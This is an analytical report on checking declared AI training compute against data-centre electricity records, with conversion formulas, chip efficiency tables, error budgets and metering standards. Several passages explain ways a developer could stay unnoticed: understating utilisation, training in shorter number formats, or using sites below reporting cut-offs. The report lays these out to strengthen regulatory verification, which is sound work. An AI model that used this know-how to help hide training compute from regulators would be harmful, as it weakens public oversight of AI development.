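# Environmental reporting as a check on AI training compute

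## Compute thresholds and the problem of checking them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. To train a language model, a developer feeds it huge quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. A large model has billions of parameters, and its training can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

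Some AI safety laws set a threshold for training compute and place extra duties on developers whose models took more than the threshold amount. Regulators mostly learn the amount from the developer and have few ways to check it. But training also uses electricity, and energy and environmental laws increasingly require data centres to report their consumption. In principle, a regulator could compare the reported electricity use with the reported compute.

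### Why regulators count operations

Regulators want to know how capable a model is, and therefore how much harm it might do, before anyone can use it. Training compute is a rough early indicator. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that across 231 language models, those trained with more compute predict text better. The trend is regular enough for researchers to describe it with formulas called scaling laws. Developers can also estimate compute while planning the training, whereas capability tests need a finished model. More compute also costs more money. The study cites an estimate that 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) costs roughly $7 million, so a threshold at that level excludes most small developers.

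The link between compute and capability is loose, however. Compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks much better than its performance on any one of them. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Developers can also improve results by letting a trained model run longer on each answer. Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, generally falls outside the training total.

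Erben and colleagues accept most of this but defend a narrower use of thresholds, which is to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer examination. That examination should then determine how risky each model is. This seems the right use for such a crude measure. It also makes checking easier, because the regulator only needs to know whether a model is above the threshold. A check with a 30 per cent error is accurate enough for a model at five times the threshold, though not for one just under it.

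### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and calls such a model a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the provision consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has this figure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that month to simplify the Act, did not change the threshold.

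The threshold may change, since Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because it now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were then about to cross the threshold. The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class on other grounds, whatever its compute. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

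The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. President Biden set it in Executive Order 14110 in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's legislature used the same figure when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar one in Illinois, SB 315. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer's duties therefore depend less on compute in those states than in Europe, where a small company that exceeds the threshold has the same duties as a large one.

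### How a regulator learns the figure

*Article 52* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold. According to the trade publication PPC Land, that includes the estimated compute and the method of estimation.

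Developers can choose between two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by how long they were used, their maximum speed, and the share of that speed the job achieved in practice, called utilisation. The parameter-based method uses the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on. For the most common designs, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

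Erben and colleagues point out that the two methods can disagree by a factor of two without anyone having lied. They would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible enough to be evidence of a breach. A developer near the threshold, whose hardware records give 1.6 × 10^25, might therefore get 0.9 × 10^25 from the parameter method and conclude that it has nothing to notify.

People can also disagree about what belongs in the total. PPC Land reported that the Commission's guidelines count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. But a developer might have one model write a million practice problems, discard nine tenths of them and train a second model on the rest. Erben and colleagues ask whether the compute used to generate the discarded problems should count, and find no settled answer. If an energy record differs from a declared figure, the difference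 may therefore reflect another way of counting rather than dishonesty.

Erben and colleagues suggest that shortly before training starts, once a developer has committed the chips, it can reasonably be said to know that it will cross the threshold. The first figure a regulator receives would then be a forecast, which an energy check cannot test because no electricity record exists yet. The check can only test the final figure, after training that typically lasts two to six months.

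A developer stands to gain by understating the figure, because Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists these duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models), and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

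Developers of open-source models have a further reason to stay under the threshold. The Act normally requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes a model's training compute and its known or estimated energy consumption, but open-source models are exempt unless they present systemic risk. An open-source developer that wrongly puts its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore avoid preparing the documentation a regulator would want to examine.

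The Commission can request documents, and it can designate a model that nobody has notified it about, but only if it becomes aware of the model. Its enforcement powers over the most advanced models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, according to the European Commission. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), written before the Act's duties applied, argued that governments often rely on self-reporting by AI companies, that the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results, and that the new rules came without robust means of spot-checking. The Commission now has enforcement powers, but the compute figure still comes from the developer.

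### Electricity as a second record

A data centre's total electricity use is its facility energy. The part that runs the servers, storage and network equipment is called the IT load. The rest goes mainly to cooling, power supply losses and the building itself. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility energy to the IT load. If a site uses 120 megawatt-hours in a day and its PUE is 1.2, its IT equipment uses 100 megawatt-hours.

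A data center's computers may have been training a model, serving customers, or doing something unrelated to AI. A regulator who starts from the electricity meter therefore has to subtract the energy used for cooling and other computing, then convert the remainder into an estimate of training operations. Each step adds uncertainty. Still, a chip cannot compute without power, and a given chip needs a roughly predictable amount of energy for a given amount of work.

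Erben and colleagues propose this check and consider it highly feasible. A regulator could infer hardware hours from the energy used during training, convert the hours into FLOP, and compare the result with the developer's own two estimates. The energy data could come from the developer's technical documentation or from wider corporate reporting on environmental impact. The main weakness they identify is that if the developer supplies both the energy and compute figures, agreement shows only that the figures are consistent, and a dishonest developer could make false figures agree. The check is much stronger when someone else holds the electricity record, such as the utility that sends the bill.

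The idea grew out of research on verification, which means confirming that a party is keeping to agreed rules. Much of the early research focused on evidence from the chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that AI chips log their own activity, that inspectors examine the logs regularly, and that governments track chips through the supply chain so that none goes missing. Erben and colleagues judged that such a system could be highly effective, but the technology did not exist when they wrote in 2025.

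Heim and colleagues proposed a check that could start sooner, using the cloud companies that rent computing to AI developers. These companies already collect billing and performance data, and could probably use it to tell whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute it had used, without seeing the customer's code. Heim and colleagues note that such records could also supply information on AI's environmental impact. Environmental reporting would work in the opposite direction, using environmental records to check compute. The cloud-based scheme is weakest when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as is common among the largest developers, whereas a separate electricity supplier has no such tie to the developer.

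Akash Wasil and colleagues included energy monitoring in their 2024 review of ways to verify an AI treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and finds power monitoring in five, including the one by Wasil and colleagues. It classes power monitoring as a way to find hidden facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers using power consumption to work out what kind of job a set of chips is doing, and judges this likely to be difficult. But the paper assumes that inspectors face a well-resourced state trying to deceive them. A company that files annual returns under ordinary business law has less capacity to deceive and more people who might report it.

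### Three different tasks

"Verifying compute" can mean at least three things. Electricity records are not equally useful for all of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten think finding undeclared sites will be the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the amount of compute that matters falls. They report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, a size that can hold roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. That limit is uncomfortably high relative to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them would pass the threshold in 29 days. They would need more than nine months to reach the American one. The research group Epoch AI, which catalogues large data centres using permits and company documents as well as satellite images, had located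 the facilities that house only about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

Environmental reports alone are of little help in finding concealed sites, since an operator hiding a site is unlikely to report on it. Grid operators and utilities are better placed to find one, because a new 10-megawatt customer is hard to overlook.

Testing a declared run is more promising. The regulator already knows the developer, the site and the dates, and checks whether the electricity supply is consistent with the declared compute. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. If the site's whole electricity supply over the period could have supported at most 9 × 10^24, then no run at that site crossed the threshold in that period, whatever else the computers were doing. This upper-bound test can clear a developer quite firmly, but it is much worse at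 catching one that under-reports. If the supply could have supported 5 × 10^25, the developer may have trained a larger model than it admits, or it may have used the difference for inference for paying customers. The regulator then has a reason to ask questions but no proof that the declaration was false. The test also assumes that the declared site is the only one involved.

The remaining task is to prove that no large run took place. Present laws do not require this, because they let developers train models of any size if they accept the resulting duties. An international agreement to limit training would require it. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The electrical version would subtract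 the energy used by all confirmed work from the metered total and examine the remainder. This is easy for chips that are switched off but hard for a busy site, where a small error in a very large total can exceed the energy used by the run in question. The accounts must also cover every site that could take part. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips might combine over a network for one large run, in which case inspectors would have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

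## Converting training compute into electricity

A regulator needs a conversion rate between kilowatt-hours and FLOP to compare an electricity record with a declared training total. The rate depends on the chips, their software and the building that houses them, so it differs between sites and changes from year to year.

### The formula

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could perform each second if it never had to wait. Training jobs reach only a fraction of that speed, called utilisation, because chips spend time fetching numbers from memory and waiting for results from other chips. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation gives each chip's actual speed. Dividing the training compute by that speed gives the total chip-seconds the run needs across all its chips.

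The next step turns chip-seconds into electricity. A chip works inside a server that also contains ordinary processors, memory, fans and network connections, and the run needs those too. The right power figure is therefore the IT power per chip, including the chip's share of the server. Multiplying chip-seconds by this power gives the IT energy, and multiplying again by PUE adds cooling and electrical losses:

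energy = training compute × IT power per chip × PUE ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

If power is in watts and speed is in FLOP per second, the calculated energy is in joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

Different parties hold the inputs. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, but to find the right figure a regulator must know which chip and number format the developer used. The site operator knows the PUE and can measure server power at the rack. Usually only the developer knows the utilisation. Erben and colleagues consider it less sensitive than a model's architecture or the size of its training data, so developers may be more willing to disclose it.

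### What electricity adds to the Commission's method

The hardware-based method in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives training compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the seconds of use, H the peak speed and U the utilisation. The electricity formula uses the same H and U but gives a separate measurement of N × L, the chip-seconds. A regulator gets this by dividing the metered energy by the PUE and the power per chip.

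An electricity record is therefore good evidence of how many chips ran and for how long, but poor evidence of how much computation they did. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With 1.2 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, the run would use about 530 megawatt-hours. If utilisation had been 30 per cent, the run would have used about the same amount of electricity but performed only 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer that reported its chip-hours honestly but understated its utilisation would pass the electricity check.

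The European Commission lets developers use any method to estimate training compute that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. It also lets them leave out several kinds of computing that use electricity, including failed experiments, model evaluations, the training of auxiliary models and the recomputation of activations, in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Recomputation has little effect on the check if the developer's utilisation figure counts only useful operations, because the repeated work then lowers that figure. The other exclusions are harder to handle because they add to the electricity used but not to the declared compute.

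In one respect, the Commission's guidelines make declared compute match metered electricity use more closely. When a developer generates private synthetic data and discards most of it, the Commission also counts the compute used for the discarded part. Erben and colleagues had left open whether to count it.

Some developers may calculate their energy figures from training compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, mentions that developers will need to track training compute to derive energy consumption. Meta has similarly estimated the carbon footprint of its Llama models from chip-hours and the chips' rated power. A regulator who converts such a figure back into compute only recovers the amount the developer declared.

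### An example with H100 chips

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for large training runs in 2024 and much of 2025. Its peak speed is close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the most common training format then. Suppose utilisation is 40 per cent, the middle of the 20 to 60 per cent range that Erben and colleagues give for language models. Suppose also that each chip and its share of the server draw 1.2 kW, and that the site's PUE is 1.2.

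Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, needs 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. At 1.2 kW per chip, the run uses 8.3 GWh of IT energy, or 10 GWh including cooling and losses. A run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 GWh.

A site drawing 100 megawatts (MW), enough for about 69,000 of these chips, uses 100 GWh in about 42 days. A site drawing 1 gigawatt (GW) uses the same amount in about four days. A run at the European threshold would take the 100 MW site 100 hours and use little more than 1 per cent of the 876 GWh the site draws in a full year.

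The power figure in this example is on the high side. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at a maximum of 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured how much power these servers draw during training. It combined readings taken every five minutes from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with readings taken every two seconds for a commercial operator's entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The data contain 116,646 power readings from nine training jobs, which ran on one to 64 servers. The jobs included language models with up to 175 billion parameters and smaller networks that classify images.

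The highest average power draw of any job was 7.79 kW per server, 76 per cent of the rated maximum, while a language model was training on the Brookhaven server. The same server drew 1.8 kW when idle and 8.4 kW in a stress test designed to load every processor fully. At 7.79 kW per server, each H100 accounts for about 0.97 kW, which would lower the estimate for 10^25 FLOP from 10 GWh to about 8 GWh.

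Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts average server power from the amount of computation each server does in one training step:

power = idle power + B × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

Here x is the number of operations per server in each step, idle power is 1.86 kW, and B is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for the image classifiers. As the server's workload increases, power rises steeply at first and then levels off. The curve predicted the energy of the jobs used to fit it with an average error of 11 per cent, and that of four other jobs with an error of 5 per cent. Estimates based on rated power had an average error of 27 per cent using the chips' rating and 37 per cent using the whole server's.

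These numbers are encouraging for a regulator, with two reservations. The largest job ran on 512 chips, whereas a frontier run may use tens of thousands and lose more time to communication. Newkirk and colleagues also left one job out of the final fit because its chips were busy only 36 per cent of the time, and its server drew just 4.6 kW. The other Brookhaven jobs kept the chips busy 77 to 93 per cent of the time. Utilisation in the formula means the share of peak speed a chip achieves, but monitoring software often uses the same word for the share of time it is busy. A chip that is busy 90 per cent of the time may achieve only 40 per cent of its peak speed, in which case a regulator who confused the two would overestimate the compute by more than a factor of two.

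Newkirk and colleagues imagine 20,000 H100s training one model for 90 days. The site would use 49 GWh based on their curve, or 68 GWh based on rated power. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 49 GWh estimate implies roughly 7.9 GWh per 10^25 FLOP.

### Newer chips and shorter numbers

By late 2026 many developers had moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, the B300 and the GB200, a B200-type chip sold in racks of 72. The cloud company DataCrunch, citing Nvidia, lists a GB200 chip at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, two and a half times the H100's speed. Power draw has risen more slowly. Andy Sun's compilation of specifications gives 72 to 120 kW for a GB200 rack, or up to 1.67 kW per chip.

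Using shorter numbers raises the speed further. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and halving the length roughly doubles the peak speed of these chips, with some loss of accuracy. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, however long the numbers are. One reason for this is that, according to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. As a result, however, two runs with identical declared compute can use very different amounts of electricity.

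The table keeps utilisation at 40 per cent and PUE at 1.2 throughout.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed (10^15 FLOP per second) | IT power per chip | Energy for 10^25 FLOP | Energy for 10^26 FLOP | Days for 10^26 at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.0 | 1.2 kW | 10 GWh | 100 GWh | 42 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 | 1.2 kW | 5.0 GWh | 50 GWh | 21 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2.5 | 1.67 kW | 5.6 GWh | 56 GWh | 23 |
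| GB200, 8-bit | 5.0 | 1.67 kW | 2.8 GWh | 28 GWh | 12 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 10.0 | 1.67 kW | 1.4 GWh | 14 GWh | 6 |

The 4-bit row is an outer limit, since Sun lists 4-bit speeds for inference and 8-bit speeds for training. According to NVIDIA's product page, the GB200 trains a very large language model four times as fast as the H100. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.5 GWh, which is between the 16-bit and 8-bit rows.

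In practice, 8-bit training saves less than half the energy because it is harder to supply data fast enough for the faster arithmetic. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that by December 2024, H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 reached 54 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers but only 39.5 per cent with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying these figures by the peak speeds gives an 8-bit run about 1.5 times as fast. If both runs draw the same power, the 8-bit run uses roughly a third less electricity.

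Measurements on an older chip support the same conclusion. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy an Nvidia A100 used to multiply matrices in 60 set-ups, varying the number format, the values in the matrices and where in memory the chip kept them. The most efficient 16-bit set-up used 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the most efficient 8-bit one used 0.79, about 30 per cent less. Across all formats, from 8-bit to 32-bit, energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5. A regulator is likely to see a narrower range, since few developers would train a frontier model entirely in 32-bit arithmetic.

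Arithmetic accounts for only part of the energy used in training. In the H100 example above, the site uses 3.6 picojoules for each counted operation. *TokenJoule* (2026), a model that adds up the energy of training from its components, puts a 16-bit matrix operation on an A100 at 0.70 picojoules. It puts fetching one byte from the chip's main memory at 105 picojoules, as much energy as 150 of those operations. Software that fetches less data, or reuses it more often, can therefore cut the energy of a run without changing its FLOP count. Generating synthetic data tends to use more electricity than ordinary training for the same compute because it usually requires more memory traffic per operation.

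Knowing the chip's model is not enough to determine its efficiency either. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested B200s and B300s, rated at 1,000 and 1,100 watts, in servers at two computing centres. The chips drew 93 and 92 per cent of their ratings while training a large vision transformer, which uses the same basic design as language models, but only 58 and 46 per cent while training ResNet-50, an older image classifier. The newer B300 trained ResNet-50 at a third of the B200's speed and, judging by the power readings, used about 2.6 times as much energy per image. Zand and colleagues suspect immature software or delays in sending the chip many small tasks, but could not tell which was responsible. The transformer result is the better guide to frontier training because language models consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. Still, the first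 runs on a new generation of chips may be much less efficient than expected from the data sheet.

### The error budget

An error budget shows how much of the uncertainty comes from each input. The table starts from the H100 estimate of 10 GWh for 10^25 FLOP and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Energy for 10^25 FLOP | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 60% to 20% | 6.7 to 20 GWh | 3.0 |
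| Number format | 8-bit to 16-bit | 5.0 to 10 GWh | 2.0 |
| Chip | GB200 to H100 | 5.6 to 10 GWh | 1.8 |
| IT power per chip | 0.74 to 1.28 kW | 6.2 to 10.6 GWh | 1.7 |
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.67 | 9.2 to 13.9 GWh | 1.5 |

Utilisation matters most and is the hardest input for outsiders to observe. The 20 to 60 per cent range covers many kinds of language model and many years, so a regulator can narrow it for a recent run by an experienced developer. But better software can raise utilisation quickly. SemiAnalysis found that 16-bit utilisation on its H100 benchmark rose from 34 to 54 per cent during 2024 with no change in hardware. If power stayed constant, the energy needed for 10^25 FLOP fell from about 11.8 to 7.4 GWh. A regulator using January's utilisation figure in December would have underestimated a developer's compute by more than a third.

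The power range runs from the lowest average for a language model in the H100 measurements to the server's full rating. The low end comes from a job that lasted about two minutes, so long training runs probably draw power nearer the top of the measured range. Once the regulator knows the servers contain H100s, it can use the fitted curve to reduce this uncertainty to roughly 10 per cent.

For PUE, the low end is the figure Alphabet reported for its data centres in 2023. The high end, 1.67, comes from Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, which puts the share of grid electricity that does useful AI work as low as about 60 per cent. This is pessimistic for a modern AI site, because Nvidia is promoting software to recover the loss and because some of the loss occurs inside the racks, where PUE does not count it. Wu and Brocklehurst (2025)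 warn in *Total Energy Model 4.0*, a study for a group of governments that cooperate on energy efficiency, that published PUE figures may be too low, because efficient sites may be more likely to publish them.

PUE also depends on what counts as IT energy. The fans inside an H100 server cool the chips, but their electricity counts as IT energy because it passes through the server's plug. An operator that replaces them with liquid cooling moves some of the cooling energy from IT to overhead. The regulator should take the power per chip and the PUE from the same site and the same measuring points, so that this energy is not missed or counted twice.

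The ranges in the table cannot simply be multiplied together, because some inputs are correlated. Chips that achieve 60 per cent of their peak speed draw close to the highest measured power, while chips that spend their time waiting draw less. With the values paired accordingly, a regulator who knows only that the developer used H100s would estimate about 2.5 to 17 GWh for 10^25 FLOP. That sevenfold range is too wide to test a declaration near a threshold.

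Disclosure by the developer narrows the uncertainty a great deal. A developer might name the number format and supply logs that show utilisation to within 10 per cent. If the regulator also knows server power to within 11 per cent and the site's PUE to within 5 per cent, and these errors are independent, the combined error is about 16 per cent, well inside the margin the Commission allows developers. Errors in the electricity meter would add a little to this. The check can therefore be fairly accurate for a cooperative developer, but much of that accuracy depends on information from the company being checked.

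### The upper-bound test

The upper-bound test needs less cooperation, because the regulator simply sets every uncertain input as if the run had been extremely efficient:

maximum compute = energy × highest peak speed × highest utilisation ÷ (lowest power per chip × lowest PUE)

For a site with H100s, the regulator might assume 8-bit numbers, 60 per cent utilisation, 0.97 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.1. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then need about 2.5 GWh, a quarter of the central estimate. If the site used less than that over the whole period, the developer cannot have crossed the European threshold there. The limit rises to 4.9 GWh if the developer can prove that it trained with 16-bit numbers.

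Rated power is the wrong choice for this test, although it looks cautious. A higher power figure raises the estimated energy per operation, which lowers the calculated maximum compute. A regulator who used the 10.2 kW rating instead of the measured 7.79 kW would put the maximum about a quarter too low, and might clear a developer that had crossed the threshold.

Spread over 90 days, 2.5 GWh is an average of just over 1 MW. The test can therefore show that a small site stayed below the European threshold, but it is of little use for a large one. A 20 MW site with H100s could have supported up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days, seventeen times the threshold. For the American threshold, the limit over 90 days is about 11 MW, so the test can rule out many more sites. At larger sites, the regulator would first have to establish how much of the electricity went to other work.

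The bound's reliability depends on whether the chosen inputs are true extremes. Kimpson and colleagues found that, even within one number format, the A100's energy per operation varied by a factor of about 1.9 with the values being multiplied. A matrix full of zeros used the least energy, but it would teach a model nothing, so an honest training run will not reach that minimum. They conclude that power measurements alone only weakly constrain hidden computation by an operator that sets out to deceive, and that the constraint becomes much tighter if inspectors can also rerun the declared work. For ordinary regulation, a sensible bound would use the best efficiency demonstrated in real training, plus a margin.

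That best figure keeps improving, so the energy equivalent of a fixed threshold keeps falling. Sun's compilation lists successive rack systems with 8-bit training speeds of 0.36, 1.2 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the last drawing 600 kW. At 40 per cent utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, the 600 kW rack would need about 1 GWh for 10^25 FLOP. If a regulator had set 10 GWh as the electrical equivalent of the European threshold, based on H100s, a run on the 600 kW racks could reach 10^26 FLOP before using that much. Legislators who put an energy figure in the law would need to revise it with every chip generation, or let the regulator calculate it from the hardware at each site. Raising the European compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP would offset about one tenfold improvement.

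### Reporting cut-offs expressed in FLOP

Environmental reporting rules usually apply only to data centres above a certain size, and the same formula can be used to check whether that size is small enough to be useful. European law sets the cut-off at 500 kW of installed IT capacity, so PUE does not enter the calculation. At 1.2 kW each, about 417 H100s would reach the cut-off. Running all year at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European compute threshold. A 1 MW cut-off would correspond to about 10^25 FLOP, roughly equal to the threshold.

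A site too small to report under the 500 kW rule could not use H100s to train a model above the European threshold within a year. Developers rarely want to wait that long, and finishing in 90 days would take about 3.9 MW of H100 capacity, well above either cut-off. Reaching the American threshold would take about 9.5 MW for a full year.

GB200s remove most of this margin. With 16-bit numbers, 500 kW of them would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the European threshold. With 8-bit numbers, they would pass the threshold in a little over six months, and reaching it in 90 days would take about 1.1 MW. A single 600 kW rack of the kind Sun lists would pass it in 58 days, and its owner would have to report under a 500 kW cut-off but not a 1 MW one.

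## What electricity meters and grid operators record

A large data centre can have thousands of electricity meters, including the sensors inside its equipment. The utility and the grid operator hold the readings from the edge of the site, while the data centre's operator and its tenants hold the rest. Meters close to the chips measure the computing most directly, but a regulator can get those readings only from the companies it is trying to check.

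### From the substation to the chip

A site that draws tens of megawatts usually takes its power at high voltage through a substation. The meter there measures all the power the site takes from the grid, including losses in the site's own transformers. The voltage and current would destroy an ordinary meter, so instrument transformers reduce both to much lower levels before they reach the meter, which scales the result back up. The grid operator's control room also receives a power reading from the substation every few seconds.

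The utility's billing meter may be the same device, or it may be further inside the site, at a single building. It records the energy used in each interval, usually 15 minutes to an hour. Large customers tend to pay for their highest demand as well as their total energy, so the utility needs interval readings, not just a monthly total. This is probably the most trustworthy record for a compute check, because the utility loses money if the meter reads low and the customer has reason to complain if it reads high.

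The utility's meter does not record power that a data centre generates and uses on site. Most data centres have diesel generators for emergencies, and some run gas turbines or fuel cells all the time. The control systems for this equipment log its output, but the operator generally doesn't share the logs unless it sells power to the grid or a permit requires it to report. Batteries are less of a problem because the meter counts the energy when they charge. They only shift the recorded consumption to a different hour and waste a little energy.

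Inside the site, submeters show how much of the total goes to each building, computer hall and cooling plant. An operator needs them to calculate PUE. In a colocation building, the landlord may also use them to bill tenants, in which case two companies with opposing interests have looked at the figures. Rack meters, often built into the power strips that servers plug into, measure the electricity used by a single cabinet of equipment. Sensors in the servers and chips measure individual machines and components, but whoever runs the computers has complete control over these sensors.

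| Meter | What it measures | Typical interval | Who holds the record | Typical error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | All power taken from the grid | Seconds for control, 5 to 60 minutes for billing | Grid operator or transmission owner | 0.2%, plus instrument transformers |
| Utility billing | Energy on one customer account | 15 to 60 minutes | Utility, with a copy to the customer | 0.2 to 0.5% at large sites, 1 to 2% at small ones |
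| Generators and batteries | Power made or stored on site | Seconds to hours | Site operator | 0.2 to 0.5% if used for billing, otherwise often 1% or more |
| Building submeter | One building, hall or cooling plant | 1 to 15 minutes | Site operator or landlord | 0.5 to 1% |
| Rack meter | Servers in one rack | Seconds to minutes | Landlord or tenant | 1 to 5% |
| Server and chip sensors | One server or chip | Under a second to several seconds | Whoever runs the computers | Several per cent |

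Published standards limit the error of billing meters. In the United States, ANSI C12.20 defines classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for high-accuracy meters. Each class number is the largest percentage error allowed under reference conditions, and the limit is higher when the current is very low. The international standard used in Europe, IEC 62053-22, has nearly identical classes, labelled 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive governs the meters of smaller European customers, and its classes A, B and C correspond to error limits of roughly 2, 1 and 0.5 per cent.

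Instrument transformers also have accuracy classes, commonly 0.3 in the United States and 0.2 in Europe. A class 0.2 meter with one current and one voltage transformer of class 0.3 could be wrong by 0.8 per cent if all the errors were in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a total of about 0.5 per cent is more likely.

A meter error of half a per cent is tiny beside the error in converting electricity to compute, which is 16 per cent even when the developer cooperates. It matters only when a regulator subtracts one large number from another. Over 90 days, half a per cent of the electricity used by a 1 GW site is about 11 GWh, slightly more than a whole training run at the European threshold would use on H100s. The problem is smaller in practice because much of a meter's error is constant. A meter that reads 0.3 per cent high in March will probably do so in April too, so a comparison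 of the two months is more accurate than either total.

### How compiled figures go wrong

Much larger errors appear when somebody combines meter readings, or fills in missing ones, to produce a figure for a site or a company. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, reviewed more than 100 publications on data centre electricity use. Estimates and projections of global use in 2020 ranged from under 200 to 1,200 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh). Kamiya and Coroamă attribute the spread to a lack of reliable data and to differences in assumptions, modelling methods and system boundaries. Even among the studies they rated highest, figures for 2023 differed by about a factor of two, from 210 to 440 TWh.

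Most of those figures came from models, so a return based on a site's own meters should be far more accurate. But metered totals can also include electricity used outside the data centres. Kamiya and Coroamă found that the four largest data centre operators used over 110 TWh across their whole businesses in 2023, of which data centres probably accounted for about 90 TWh. Treating the company totals as data centre consumption would overstate it by more than a fifth.

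The difficulty at a single site is often that the utility and the data centre operator draw its boundary differently. A utility may have one account for a campus of three buildings, only one of which trains models, while the operator reports each building separately. Conversely, large data centres commonly take power through two or more separate feeds so that the site can keep running if one fails. Someone who reads only one of two equally loaded feeds will record half the electricity.

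Colocation also makes it harder to determine a developer's power use from utility records. If a developer rents a third of a 60 MW building, the utility's record covers three times the power available to that developer. The landlord's submeters can separate the tenants' electricity use if the landlord measures each tenant individually and keeps the readings.

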